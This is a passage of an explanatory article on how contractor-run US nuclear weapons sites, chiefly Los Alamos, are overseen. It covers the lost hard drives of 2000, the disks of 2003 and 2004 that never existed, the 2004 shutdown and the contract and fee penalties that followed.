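# Security failures and changes of operator at contractor-run US nuclear weapons sites

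## How a contractor-operated nuclear site works

The United States government owns the laboratories and factories that design, build and maintain its nuclear weapons, but it hires companies, universities or partnerships of the two to run them. The Department of Energy (DOE) acts for the government as owner, and since 2000 an agency within it, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has overseen the weapons sites. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists built the first atomic bombs, has had three operators: the University of California (UC) until 2006, a partnership called Los Alamos National Security (LANS) until 2018, and Triad National Security since then. Y-12 in Tennessee, which stores and machines enriched uranium, has also changed operators. At both sites the government replaced the operator after security failures, and at Los Alamos it did so a second time after safety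 accidents. How much a new operator can improve security depends on how responsibility for protecting the site is divided between the operator and the government.

### The owner and the operator

*Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the scale of the site in 2007. The laboratory had about 13,000 employees and 2,700 structures on some 40 square miles. Security took about $188 million (7 per cent) of its budget of about $2.7 billion and employed over 900 people. The wartime builders had spread the site out for safety and security, which left the guards of 2007 with 155 miles of road and 49 technical areas to protect.

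The federal government owns the land, buildings, plutonium and secrets, but the staff work for the operator. Under the current Los Alamos contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), workers employed at the laboratory by Triad, the operator, are not government employees. The government owns most of the records they produce, with exceptions that include personnel files, legal papers and Triad's correspondence with its head offices. When the contract ends, Triad must send the government's records wherever the contracting officer directs, which can mean to the next operator.

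Officials call this kind of agreement a management and operating contract. NNSA awarded Triad's in June 2018 for five years, with five one-year options. NNSA reimburses the allowable costs of running the laboratory, from wages to repairs, and pays a fee on top. For the first year, NNSA estimated that the work Triad would do for it and DOE would cost about $1.8 billion, and offered a fee of at most $40.8 million, a little over 2 per cent of that. About $18 million of the fee was fixed. The rest was award fee, which depends on the government's yearly rating. Triad received $33.1 million in total for the year.

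### What the guards, vaults and fences protect

The most dangerous material at these sites is plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, legally termed special nuclear material. DOE sorts it into four categories by quantity and how easily it could be made into a weapon, with Category I the highest-risk. In 2007, only one facility at Los Alamos stored and processed Category I material.

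The laboratory's secrets were far more spread out than its nuclear material. GAO listed millions of classified documents, about 60,000 classified parts for weapons or research, and over 4,300 items of classified removable media, such as portable disks and drives, which the laboratory had to account for individually. Storage areas included 111 vault-type rooms, and one of the laboratory's five computer networks handled classified information. Secrets and nuclear material need different defences because an inventory check can reveal that plutonium is missing but not that someone has copied a file.

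Security starts with hiring. Before Triad selects an uncleared applicant for a job that needs a clearance, it must check the person's education, references, credit and last three years of employment, and test for illegal drugs. DOE then decides whether to grant the clearance. Until DOE grants it, the new employee may not see classified information or handle special nuclear material. Even with a clearance, an employee may see a particular document or part only if their work requires it, a condition known as need-to-know.

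The second line of defence is the place itself. DOE's rules in 2007 divided a site into areas, most of them nested one inside another, as GAO set out:

| Area | What staff may keep there | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Property Protection Area | Nothing classified | Locks, access controls, warning signs, guards |
| Limited Area | Classified documents, media and parts; Category III material | Physical barriers, detection of intruders, escorts for visitors |
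| Exclusion Area | As in a Limited Area | A further barrier; escorts for any visitor without both clearance and need-to-know |
| Protected Area | Classified matter; Category II material | Fence sensors and monitored alarms, vehicle barriers, searches on entry and exit, identity checks by armed guards or machines |
| Material Access Area | Classified matter; Category I material | Barriers strong enough to delay an intruder |

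Barriers in the innermost area only have to delay an intruder until the protective force, the site's armed guards, arrives. A planning document called the design basis threat describes how strong an attack the guards should expect. Planners must also consider whether an intruder could combine several small lots of material into one that belongs in a higher category, which DOE calls roll-up. Staff measure the material, log each movement and take periodic inventories, so that a theft the guards missed should still show up in the records.

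### One storage rule, from order to fee

In 2007, a technician at Los Alamos had to store a classified weapon part in an approved container, a vault, or a vault-type room, inside a Limited Area or a more strictly controlled area. This rule was in a DOE manual on physical protection, one of the many orders and manuals called directives.

A Department of Energy (DOE) directive applies to a site's operator only when its attachment, the Contractor Requirements Document, becomes part of the operator's contract. One such directive, a manual on security planning, required officials to put the attachment into every site contract that involved classified information or nuclear material and contained DOE's standard Security clause.

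That clause is in Triad's contract today and makes Triad responsible for protecting all classified matter in its possession against sabotage, espionage, loss and theft. A second clause requires Triad to comply with every directive on a list attached to the contract, and a federal contracting officer can change that list without Triad's consent. The officer must first give notice, and Triad then has 30 days to report how the change would affect cost, schedule and performance before the officer decides. Such amendments are routine. The version of the contract on NNSA's public page of contract documents, *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, incorporates changes up to number 186, though many of them only add money.

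The field office, staffed by NNSA employees posted at the site, checks on the contractor. Triad must give them complete access to facilities, information and personnel, and NNSA alone decides how closely they look. When LANS ran the laboratory, the office surveyed its security every year and rated each topic, such as the guards or the protection of classified information, green, yellow or red. The laboratory's record on the storage rule is discouraging evidence of how well this oversight works. Outside reviewers had cited Los Alamos for years for keeping parts in unapproved containers, and in 2008 GAO found that the laboratory still had no complete solution.

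Finally, NNSA publishes criteria each year for rating the operator and setting its award fee. NNSA's *FY 2023 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Triad, which is typical in its layout, had five goals. Nuclear weapons work carried 40 per cent of the award fee, about $10.9 million. Security was one of eight objectives under a goal called "Mission Enablement", which carried 25 per cent, or $6.8 million, and also covered construction, finance, legal affairs and purchasing. Cybersecurity shared a separate objective with information technology. The plan did not give security its own share of the fee, so a technician's misplacing a weapon part has very little effect on the fee unless it leads to something worse. NNSA reserved the right to cap the ratings after a significant security event, and one federal official sets the final fee without needing Triad's agreement.

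In August 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) replaced eight security orders, including *Information Security* (2011), with *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), known as Order 470.7. Its stated aim is to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with protection that fits the risks at each site. Under the new order, the operator works out its own arrangements for secure storage and vault construction, within federal regulations, and writes them into a site security plan that a designated federal official must approve. Only federal officials may accept a security risk on the government's behalf. An approved plan has the force of a DOE order, so a breach of it can still bring a fine.

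Operators switch to the new order at different times, because the old requirements stay in force in each contract until someone formally changes it. DOE approved the order on 5 August, and Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory near Chicago, adopted it quickly. The directives list in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* includes the order from 18 August and removes several older security orders the same day. The order is part of a wider overhaul, which ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) describes as an effort to cut burdensome processes. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 directives revised or cancelled in the first phase, 34 of them in that laboratory's own contract. Berkeley's managers say this does not weaken DOE's commitment to security standards, but the new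 order is too recent for anyone to have tested that.

### What the operator can lose

A contractor first risks losing its fee, and not only through a bad rating. A separate clause in Triad's contract allows the contracting officer to cut fee that Triad has already earned, including the fixed part, if Triad fails to safeguard classified information. For a failure that could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, such as the loss of Top Secret material, the cut is 26 to 100 per cent of the fee for that period. If the likely damage is "serious", the level associated with Secret material, the cut is 11 to 25 per cent, and for lesser failures it is up to 10 per cent. The officer must weigh mitigating factors, including how much control Triad had over the event and whether it found the problem itself, and these can bring the cut below the range. In Triad's first year, a 100 per cent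 cut would have come to $33.1 million, compared with the roughly $1.8 billion it cost to run the laboratory.

DOE can impose civil penalties on an operator that breaks its rules on classified information, and the Secretary of Energy can order the operator to correct specific faults. The Secretary sent LANS such a compliance order in July 2007, after a subcontractor's employee had taken classified material out of the laboratory. If LANS had violated the order, it would have faced penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day until it complied. The operator and its employees can also face criminal charges for disclosing secrets or failing to protect them.

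NNSA's contracting officer may also require Triad to remove its most senior manager from the job for serious deficiencies in performance, if the head of NNSA or the Secretary approves.

A contractor's largest possible loss is its contract. NNSA can decline an option year or hold a recompetition, which opens the work to rival bids. It can also extend a contract without inviting other offers. According to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*, the agency did this for the Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia National Laboratories, giving it up to ten more years, potentially worth about $63.55 billion.

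However, the operator is protected from some financial risks. It has no money invested in the land or buildings, and it recovers its allowable costs whether the year went well or badly. If a nuclear accident harms the public, DOE indemnifies the operator up to a legal limit and does not normally require it to carry insurance for such accidents. Triad would not keep the savings from hiring fewer guards or delaying a new vault, so it has little reason to skimp on security as a private owner might. But it can only spend what Congress and NNSA provide. When a sensor stays broken for months, the operator may have been slow to repair it or the government slow to fund the repair, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which.

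### The outside checkers

The contract makes the operator responsible for finding and correcting its own faults, whether or not NNSA has checked for them, and the field office uses the operator's findings in its own assessments. The operator and the field office both work at the site year after year. Three other bodies monitor it from a greater distance.

DOE has its own security inspectors, who do not answer to NNSA. In 2007 they worked in the Office of Independent Oversight and inspected Los Alamos about every 18 months. They reviewed much the same areas as the field office's survey: guards, physical security, classified information, nuclear material, personnel and computers. The operator had to act on their findings, and the results of both the inspections and the survey affected its fee.

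DOE's Inspector General audits and investigates the whole department, including its site operators. In July 2007 it found that Los Alamos was still not tracking all its classified parts and lacked basic safeguards such as regular inventories.

GAO is outside the department and reports to Congress. For its 2008 report, its auditors worked for about fifteen months, visited Los Alamos three times and reviewed eight years of inspection results. They could recommend changes but not order them. They urged NNSA to require the laboratory to write a long-term security plan and to tie a meaningful amount of money to carrying it out. NNSA sent general comments on the report but did not specifically address the recommendations.

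## The missing hard drives of 2000

In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives holding nuclear weapons secrets were missing from a vault. The University of California had run the laboratory since the Second World War, and several senators wanted the government to dismiss it. The Department of Energy kept the university but rewrote its contract, so the episode can be used to judge a milder remedy than changing the operator.

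### The warnings of 1999

The laboratory was already in trouble when the drives disappeared. In March 1999 it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist whom the FBI had questioned about China's suspected theft of American warhead designs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) describes how investigators then found that Lee had moved secret files between 1993 and 1997 onto an unclassified computer system accessible from the internet, and from there onto portable tapes. He copied more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages.

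Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts in December 1999 and persuaded a judge to hold him without bail. He was in solitary confinement when the hard drives vanished, and his former colleagues knew it. After 278 days in custody, he pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge told him he had been "terribly wronged" by the way the government held him before trial. The tapes were still missing at the end of 2001.

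Soon after Lee's dismissal, President Clinton asked for a review of security at the weapons laboratories. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), chaired by the former senator Warren Rudman, completed it in about 90 days. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), the report of the later inquiry into the hard drives, says the panel analysed about 115 investigations and reports written between 1979 and 1999. Reviewers had repeatedly reported the same faults over those two decades. Rudman's panel concluded that DOE was "incapable of reforming itself", and blamed a tangled bureaucracy and a culture at the laboratories that held security in low regard. When panel members asked senior officials whom they answered to, the usual reply was "It depends." Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had until recently answered to nine separate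 DOE security organisations.

The panel also cited a 1998 government assessment of how DOE controlled its operators. The assessment found that, short of cancelling a whole contract, the department lacked adequate rewards and penalties to make an operator attend to security day to day.

Rudman's panel proposed moving nuclear weapons work into a new agency, either partly independent within DOE or wholly outside it. Congress chose the first option, and Clinton signed the law creating NNSA on 5 October 1999. The agency began work on 1 March 2000. AIP's *Bill Richardson Testifies on New National Nuclear Security Administration* (2000) reported that Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and leading House members still disagreed the next day about how to put the law into effect. The panel had warned that reorganisation would probably not be enough, because security depended most on the attitudes of the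 people who ran the laboratories each day.

### From an empty bag to a photocopier

The two drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), a group of specialists who find and disable nuclear devices. Each drive was about the size of a pack of cards and fitted into a laptop. The drives held information on disarming nuclear weapons, and Baker and Hamilton judged that it could also help a hostile country or group design one. NEST kept three identical kits in a vault in X Division, where the laboratory designs weapons. Eighty-three people had access to that vault, and 26 NEST members could enter it without restriction.

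The drives were present at the last full inventory, in January 2000. *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (Orr, 2000) reported that FBI investigators later settled on 28 March as the likely date of their disappearance. Nobody noticed until 7 May, when a wildfire was approaching the laboratory and a worker went to move one of the kits to a fireproof vault. The locked bag for the drives was empty. According to congressional testimony reported in Orr's *Los Alamos stumbles again on security*, the worker replaced them with drives from another kit and locked that set away.

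The fire forced everyone out the next day. Staff came back on 22 May and started searching on 24 May. By 30 May they had established that the drives were not on loan to another laboratory for an exercise, and the next day the laboratory's security officials confirmed the loss. John Browne, the laboratory's director, testified that he heard of it on 31 May, though Baker and Hamilton say senior managers learned of it on 1 June. DOE's rules required a report within eight hours of discovery, but it learned of the loss on 1 June, more than three weeks after staff first found the drives missing.

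On 16 June investigators found both drives behind a photocopier. It was inside X Division's secure area but outside the vault, in a spot searchers had already checked, as Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000) noted. Nobody had been able to account for the drives for about six weeks, counting from 7 May, or possibly for five months, counting from the January inventory. Bart Stupak, a congressman from Michigan, complained that the public library in Menominee had a more sophisticated tracking system.

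The FBI lifted fingerprints and planned polygraph tests for all 83 people with access, but closed its inquiry in January 2001 without finding out who had moved the drives. Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001) reported that the FBI had found no evidence that outsiders were involved or that the secrets had been compromised. A year later the US Attorney's office closed the case without charging anyone, according to POGO's *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos* (2002).

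These results are only partly reassuring. Browne thought that recent controls had made it impossible to copy the drives at the laboratory, but he conceded that one of the 26 NEST members could have taken them home and copied them without anyone knowing. If the first search of the copier area was thorough, someone put the drives back, presumably someone who could enter X Division. Baker and Hamilton did not go that far, writing that they did not know whether the drives had been lost, misplaced or stolen.

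### Thorough rules and confused responsibility

On 13 June, while the drives were still missing, Richardson had asked Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to review the loss. To avoid interfering with the criminal inquiry, they did not interview anyone already identified as possibly involved. They spoke to dozens of other people, visited the laboratory, and looked for the conditions that had made such a loss likely.

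Baker and Hamilton called DOE's rules for protecting classified information "rigorous and thorough", and found no evidence that a gap in them had caused the loss. Someone had broken the rules by taking the drives out of the vault without accounting for them, and others had broken them by failing to report the loss in time. Some laboratory employees disputed the second point, arguing that the drives were not really missing until 30 May, when staff ruled out the loan. The laboratory's managers rejected this and said that the eight hours began on 7 May. Baker and Hamilton concluded that employees who could defend a three-week delay did not understand the rules or did not respect them.

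Some of the reviewers' recommendations seem inconsistent with their praise for the rules. They wanted NNSA to consider sign-out procedures for vaults, bar codes on disks, encryption, and an end to shared vaults (NEST shared its vault with another programme). A reliable sign-out record might have resolved the question that the FBI could not answer. The reviewers also thought that large collections of secrets needed more protection than the individual documents in them. The documents on the drives were probably correctly classified as Secret, but losing all of them at once was much more dangerous than losing one.

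The reviewers also worried that the sheer number of rules was needlessly confusing, and officials often changed the rules without consulting the people who had to follow them. Some employees could no longer run computer programs they needed, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

The reviewers' most serious finding was that nobody was clearly in charge. They asked officials and staff at each level who was responsible for security at the laboratory and in NEST, and the answers contradicted one another:

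| Who answered | Their view |
|---|---|
| Some DOE officials who directly oversaw NEST | The laboratory's managers were responsible |
| NNSA's acting deputy administrator for defence programmes | His own office was responsible |
| The laboratory's managers | DOE was essentially responsible |
| The laboratory's security staff | NEST was special and exempt from the usual oversight |
| A former chair of the UC president's advisory committee on the laboratories | He had no idea that UC was responsible |

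The last answer is the most striking because UC's contract clearly made the university responsible for security. The former chair was an eminent scientist with decades of experience in intelligence and nuclear weapons, so ignorance of the field does not explain the answer. Putting the duty in the contract had not been enough to make the university's leaders act on it, or even know about it.

DOE inspectors had also not identified the weaknesses in NEST's arrangements before the drives disappeared. Two DOE offices had overlapping duties to check on security.

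### Fear of reporting

When Baker and Hamilton visited in August 2000, they found employees frightened by the Lee prosecution and by the FBI agents in their corridors. Some had taken second mortgages to pay for lawyers. One said of the officials who oversaw the laboratory, "A year ago they were partners. Now they are policemen." Another recalled that three or four years earlier, DOE's regional office in Albuquerque had encouraged staff to report more security violations. The staff did so, recorded incidents shot up, and officials "started coming after us".

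Inspectors see only a small part of what happens in a laboratory and rely on employees to tell them about the rest. An employee who expects to be punished for admitting a mistake is safest saying nothing and hoping to fix it. Eugene Habiger, the retired general in charge of security policy at DOE, told Congress that laboratory officials might have tried to find the missing drives before facing the embarrassment of reporting the loss.

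The two reviewers therefore recommended ending DOE's "zero tolerance" policy on information security. They objected to treating every lapse as a possible crime, but they still wanted prosecutors to pursue real crimes and specific people to be accountable for security.

They did not question the people who first noticed the empty bag, so they could not show that fear caused the three-week delay. The fire accounts for about two weeks of it. But the laboratory's treatment of those people would not have encouraged anyone else to speak up. By 21 June the laboratory had moved the two NEST members who discovered the loss to an area where they had no access to classified information, as Orr reported, and UC had suspended six managers with pay.

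### Why the reviewers left security with UC

Before the drives went missing, Richardson had tried to solve the problem of divided responsibility by appointing Habiger, whom officials and the press called the "security czar". Habiger controlled security policy and budgets across the department, but he was outside the chain of command that ran the laboratory, so he could not give orders to the scientists in X Division or their managers.

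Baker and Hamilton thought the appointment of a security czar in Washington was well meant but bound to fail. He lacked the authority to do the job, but his presence allowed everyone else to treat security as his responsibility, as laboratory managers had done. Baker and Hamilton wanted responsibility to run in a single line from the head of NNSA through each level of management to the individual employee. Inspectors would remain outside that line so that they did not judge their own work.

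The reviewers applied the same reasoning to UC. One proposal was to leave the university in charge of science and give security to someone else. The reviewers advised against this for as long as UC ran the laboratory. A separate company could guard the vault door, but the people carrying drives in and out would still be UC scientists, and their managers would have one more reason to think that security was somebody else's concern. The reviewers also pointed out that no guard could stop these scientists from walking out of X Division every day with the most sensitive secrets in their heads.

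Their advice did not settle whether UC should keep the contract. They said only that whoever ran the laboratory should also run its security.

### The new terms of January 2001

At a hearing on 21 June 2000, several senators called for an end to UC's contract. Nine days later Richardson chose to restructure it instead, and asked General John Gordon, whom the Senate had just confirmed as head of NNSA, to work out how.

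Richardson accepted Gordon's first proposals on 17 October. UC would appoint a vice president to oversee the laboratories and set up a council of senior managers reporting to the university's president, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Richardson Accepts Recommendations for Improving Security at Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (2000). UC would also bring in outside experts in security and project management. Madelyn Creedon, an NNSA official, said the government wanted to keep UC "on the hook" and had decided against giving security to a separate subcontractor, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOE Authorizes Restructuring of Lab Contracts* (2000). John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, called the plan "business as usual" and accused DOE of coddling its contractor.

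The final agreement came on 19 January 2001, in the same week that the FBI closed its inquiry. It extended UC's contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore, the other weapons laboratory it ran, by three years to 30 September 2005. The two contracts were worth more than $2 billion together. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department And University of California Extend Management Contracts For Defense Labs* (2001) lists the new terms. Besides the vice president and the outside experts, there were three new ways to penalise poor performance:

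- The head of NNSA could order the removal of a laboratory's top manager, with the Secretary of Energy's approval.
- UC had to meet DOE's expectations on priorities such as security and nuclear safety before it could receive all or part of its performance fee.
- After a serious enough failure in security, safety or environmental protection, DOE could take back some or all of the fee that UC had already earned.

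The government now had penalties short of cancelling the contract, which the 1998 assessment had found it lacked. Triad's current contract gives the government similar powers to remove the top manager and cut earned fee. The new vice president position was also a direct response to the discovery that a senior UC adviser had not known of the university's duty.

The new terms did less to address fear. DOE could now cut UC's fee according to an incident's severity, but its announcement included no credit for finding and reporting an incident promptly, which Triad's contract does give. The penalty was also awkward for a university because UC returned much of its fee to the laboratories for research, so part of any cut would fall on scientists who had nothing to do with the lapse.

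DOE said the three extra years would give UC time to show that the changes worked. The laboratory reported more disks missing in 2003 and 2004, although investigators found that the two reported in July 2004 had never existed. Before the extension ran out, security and financial scandals had led DOE to open the Los Alamos contract to competitive bidding, according to Physics Today's *National lab contracts extended*.

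## The missing disks of 2003 and 2004 and the laboratory shutdown

Between November 2003 and July 2004, Los Alamos reported classified disks missing three times. Investigators concluded that staff had probably destroyed the disks in the first two cases without recording it. The two disks in the third case had never existed, which DOE confirmed in January 2005. By then, the laboratory's director had halted nearly all its work, and some of it did not return to normal until May.

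### Three reports of missing disks

After losing the hard drives in 2000, the laboratory introduced bar codes and sign-out sheets for its classified drives. POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos* alleged that staff had used these measures carelessly. The watchdog group's unnamed sources said that a classified drive had been missing since October 2002 and that staff had put the bar code on its holder instead of on the drive. The holder later turned up without the drive.

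In late 2003 the laboratory lost track of a larger batch of disks. The *Los Angeles Times* article "10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work" put the number at ten, while GAO later counted nine. Laboratory officials thought most of the disks held budget and personnel information. DOE concluded that staff had probably destroyed them before moving the collection to another building. Robert Foley, UC's new vice president for laboratory management, stopped work with classified disks for about two weeks while employees retrained.

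The next item went missing in spring 2004 and was already due for destruction. Hoffman's *UC Halts Los Alamos' Classified Work* (2004) reported that laboratory officials again believed someone had destroyed it and got the paperwork wrong. Nextgov dates the laboratory's report to 20 May. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), which appears to describe the same disk, dates the discovery to March and says staff reported the incident properly.

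On 7 July 2004, staff preparing for experiments in the weapons physics directorate could not find two Zip disks. This looked much worse than earlier losses. A laboratory spokesman said the disks held data for current research and nobody had planned to destroy them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified Disks Missing From Los Alamos Lab*. Searchers went through more than 2,000 safes and vaults, and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham authorised polygraph tests.

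### How disks that never existed went missing

DOE's investigators concluded that two disks appeared to be missing in July only because the inventory list was wrong. Staff had recorded bar codes for disks that nobody ever created, according to the DOE report quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released*. A separate FBI investigation and a UC inquiry reached the same conclusion.

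An honest count should have exposed the mistake quickly. But the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, told Congress that two employees had signed an inventory sheet showing that the disks existed, although no one had taken an inventory, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. GAO described this as falsifying records to cover up the original error. Because of the sheet, investigators had evidence that someone had apparently seen two disks that nobody could now find, as they would have had after a theft.

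Rumours that the disks had never existed reached a New Mexico television station by mid-August, but neither the laboratory nor the FBI would confirm them. Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, later told Congress that it had taken "several months to realize what happened" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities*, 2005).

Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, compared the episode to a false positive in a medical test and pointed out that a wrong inventory was better than a real loss. But the same fault could have hidden a real loss, because a stolen disk can stay listed as present for as long as employees sign for it without looking.

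The federal overseers had not noticed the weakness either. According to *Testimony of Linton F. Brooks* (2005), NNSA's security staff at Los Alamos were surprised by what the investigation revealed, though they had already known about all the safety problems. Brooks found that at some sites such staff spent much of their time reviewing paperwork and observed security first-hand only during an annual survey lasting less than a month.

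### Stopping the laboratory

On 14 July, a week after the disks went missing, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing the required eye protection. Nanos stopped all work with classified removable media the next day, and on 16 July he suspended all laboratory activities except those designated as critical. Laboratory officials told GAO that in both incidents employees had ignored procedures and then tried to hide what had happened.

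Nanos also worried about UC's contract, which DOE had decided in 2003 to open to rival bids. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reported that he told employees they could "kiss the University of California goodbye" if one of the "cowboys" who thought the rules did not apply to them did something stupid.

Laboratory managers and NNSA's field office sorted the work into 384 activities and restarted the least dangerous first:

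| Risk level | Activities | Typical work | Nearly all resumed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial work | November 2004 |
| 3 (high) | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | February 2005 |

The shutdown therefore lasted the often-quoted ten months in only a small part of the laboratory. Some hazardous work, such as explosive tests for urgent weapons programmes, never stopped, but ran under special NNSA oversight until May 2005.

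Before resuming low-risk work, each employee had to meet a supervisor, commit to the rules and complete some training. For riskier work, the team had to assess its own operations, and a board of laboratory managers and federal officials reviewed the result. Nanos and the head of the field office then had to approve the restart. Work with classified removable media also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy. The teams identified 430 safety and security problems that they had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that they could fix later.

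On 23 July Abraham extended the halt on classified removable media to the whole department. He said there was no evidence of the same problems elsewhere, although Sandia had reported a missing classified floppy disk the week before. Under the plan in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004), each site had to count every accountable item and satisfy an independent team before restarting. Nearly all did so within six weeks. The sites outside Los Alamos told GAO that the halt had cost them $13.2 million in total.

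### What it cost and who paid

NNSA put the cost of the Los Alamos shutdown at up to $370 million, and the laboratory put it at $121 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its employees spent on the shutdown.

To explain why the two estimates differed, GAO used an imaginary unit with daily labour costs of $10,000 that spends 40 per cent of its time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work. Under the laboratory's method, the shutdown costs $6,000 a day once the low-risk work restarts and $1,000 a day once the moderate-risk work restarts. Under NNSA's method, it costs the full $10,000 a day until everything has restarted. NNSA also included far more of the laboratory's overheads, and its officials acknowledged that their figure was an upper limit and too high. The laboratory's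 figure was too low, since including the overheads it had left out would have raised it to about $155 million.

The delays also affected other sites. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, a component that every nuclear weapon needs, because Los Alamos could not supply a part. Los Alamos fell six months behind on an X-ray facility for testing weapon designs and cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors. Programme managers told GAO that almost all the programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, though some did so by cutting tests or the time for analysing results.

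The government paid for most of the shutdown because its contract with UC covered the cost of stopping work for safety or security reasons. NNSA proposed to refuse to reimburse only $14.3 million, and was still negotiating over that sum in November 2005. Greg Walden, a congressman from Oregon, called it "outrageous" to let the university off.

UC lost part of its fee instead. NNSA (2005) rated the laboratory's operations unsatisfactory, which cost the university $2.1 million, and Brooks took away just over $3 million more. UC received $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million, which was less than the fixed part of its fee. The Spokesman-Review reported that UC had earned $6.8 million the year before. NNSA described the cut as the largest it had ever imposed on a national laboratory, but the cut came to only about 4 per cent of the laboratory's own estimate of the shutdown's cost. A UC spokesman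 said in Government Executive's *Nuclear agency withholds more than $5 million from Los Alamos operator* (2005) that the university had deserved the penalty.

### Dismissals and distrust

The laboratory suspended 23 employees during the investigations, 19 over the disks and four over the laser accident. In September 2004, *Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004) reported that five people had been forced out. Brooks later told Congress that the laboratory had dismissed three people, demoted several supervisors and suspended others without pay. The two who had signed the false inventory sheet were among those dismissed.

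At first the staff seemed gloomy but willing. One programme manager described the extra training to Physics Today as "a slightly bitter pill" and said people were pleased to be able to give their views. The mood did not last, and in 2005 the magazine published the article *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management*.

The punishments may have worsened the fear of reporting that Baker and Hamilton had found in 2000. Two days after the disks went missing, Nanos announced that anyone who could not keep track of classified material could not work at Los Alamos. In a letter printed in AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004), Domenici urged those responsible to come forward and admit their errors, but Nanos's warning had given them good reason not to. This does not excuse the false sheet. Recording two extra bar codes was a clerical error, and the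 employees turned it into a national security investigation by covering it up.

### Fewer disks, kept in libraries

GAO reported that after the losses of late 2003, the laboratory cut its stock of classified removable media from over 80,000 items to about 35,000 by moving the information onto secure networks and destroying the disks. During the shutdown it cut the stock again, to about 20,000. Brooks gave slightly different figures, from over 90,000 in January 2004 to about 23,000 in September. The number fell much further after the change of operator in 2006.

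The laboratory moved the remaining items into 20 central libraries, each run by security specialists. Scientists had to check a disk out from a trained custodian, who was responsible for tracking it. The custodians counted the stock every day at first, and every week after NNSA relaxed the rule in February 2005. Scientists no longer vouched for the presence of the disks they used, which should make it harder for them to hide a mistake by signing a sheet.

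DOE's longer-term plan was to stop using the disks. Abraham had announced it on 7 May 2004, two months before the July alarm, and POGO had been calling for it for several years. Under the plan, which officials called diskless computing, classified files would stay on central servers, and scientists would work on them from desktop computers that could not copy them to portable media. Brooks expected this to reduce accidents and theft. It also puts many more secrets in one place, a danger that Baker and Hamilton had raised over the drives lost in 2000.

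### Whether the shutdown was proportionate

Nanos could not have known in mid-July that the two disks had never existed, the fact that makes the shutdown look absurd in hindsight. He was also dealing with other problems. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. Electrical accidents had nearly killed workers in September 2003 and March 2004. Nanos could also point out that Foley had already tried a two-week halt, after which there were two more reports of missing media.

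Nanos had support from outside the laboratory. Senior NNSA officials agreed with the shutdown, and POGO had been calling for one. Joe Barton, who chaired the House committee that oversaw DOE, also backed it, although he wanted UC to pay some of the cost. Nanos told Congress that the money was an investment in safety and security, because more than 3,000 problems had come to light. The laboratory itself, however, judged that almost nine in ten of them could wait until after work had restarted.

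The strongest argument against the shutdown is that it was too broad. About 89 per cent of the suspended activities were low-risk, and stopping unclassified office work did not help to find disks or make lasers safer. The head of the field office had earlier discussed a series of smaller halts at individual facilities, but he and the laboratory's managers had not agreed on a plan. Smaller halts would have let most of the office staff keep working, but they might still have delayed the weapons programmes, because those delays came mainly from suspending the high-risk work that most needed checking.

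It is also doubtful that the shutdown changed how people behaved. Laboratory officials told GAO that the trouble arose because employees had long believed the precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary, not because rules were lacking or unknown. In May 2005 DOE's chief inspector, Michael Kilpatrick, reported significant improvements but also early failures to apply the new rules on removable media, according to *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*. The next month, just after the shutdown officially ended, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One of them went to hospital and did not tell the laboratory's managers about the accident for seven weeks.

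## The 2005 competition and the for-profit contract

On 30 April 2003, more than a year before the shutdown, DOE announced that it would invite rival bids to run Los Alamos. It acted mainly because of fraud and poor record-keeping in the laboratory's purchasing, not because of the missing drives and disks. In December 2005 it chose a company in which UC was one of four partners. The new contract raised the maximum fee about ninefold, on the theory that an operator with more to lose would run the laboratory better.

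### The purchasing scandal of 2002

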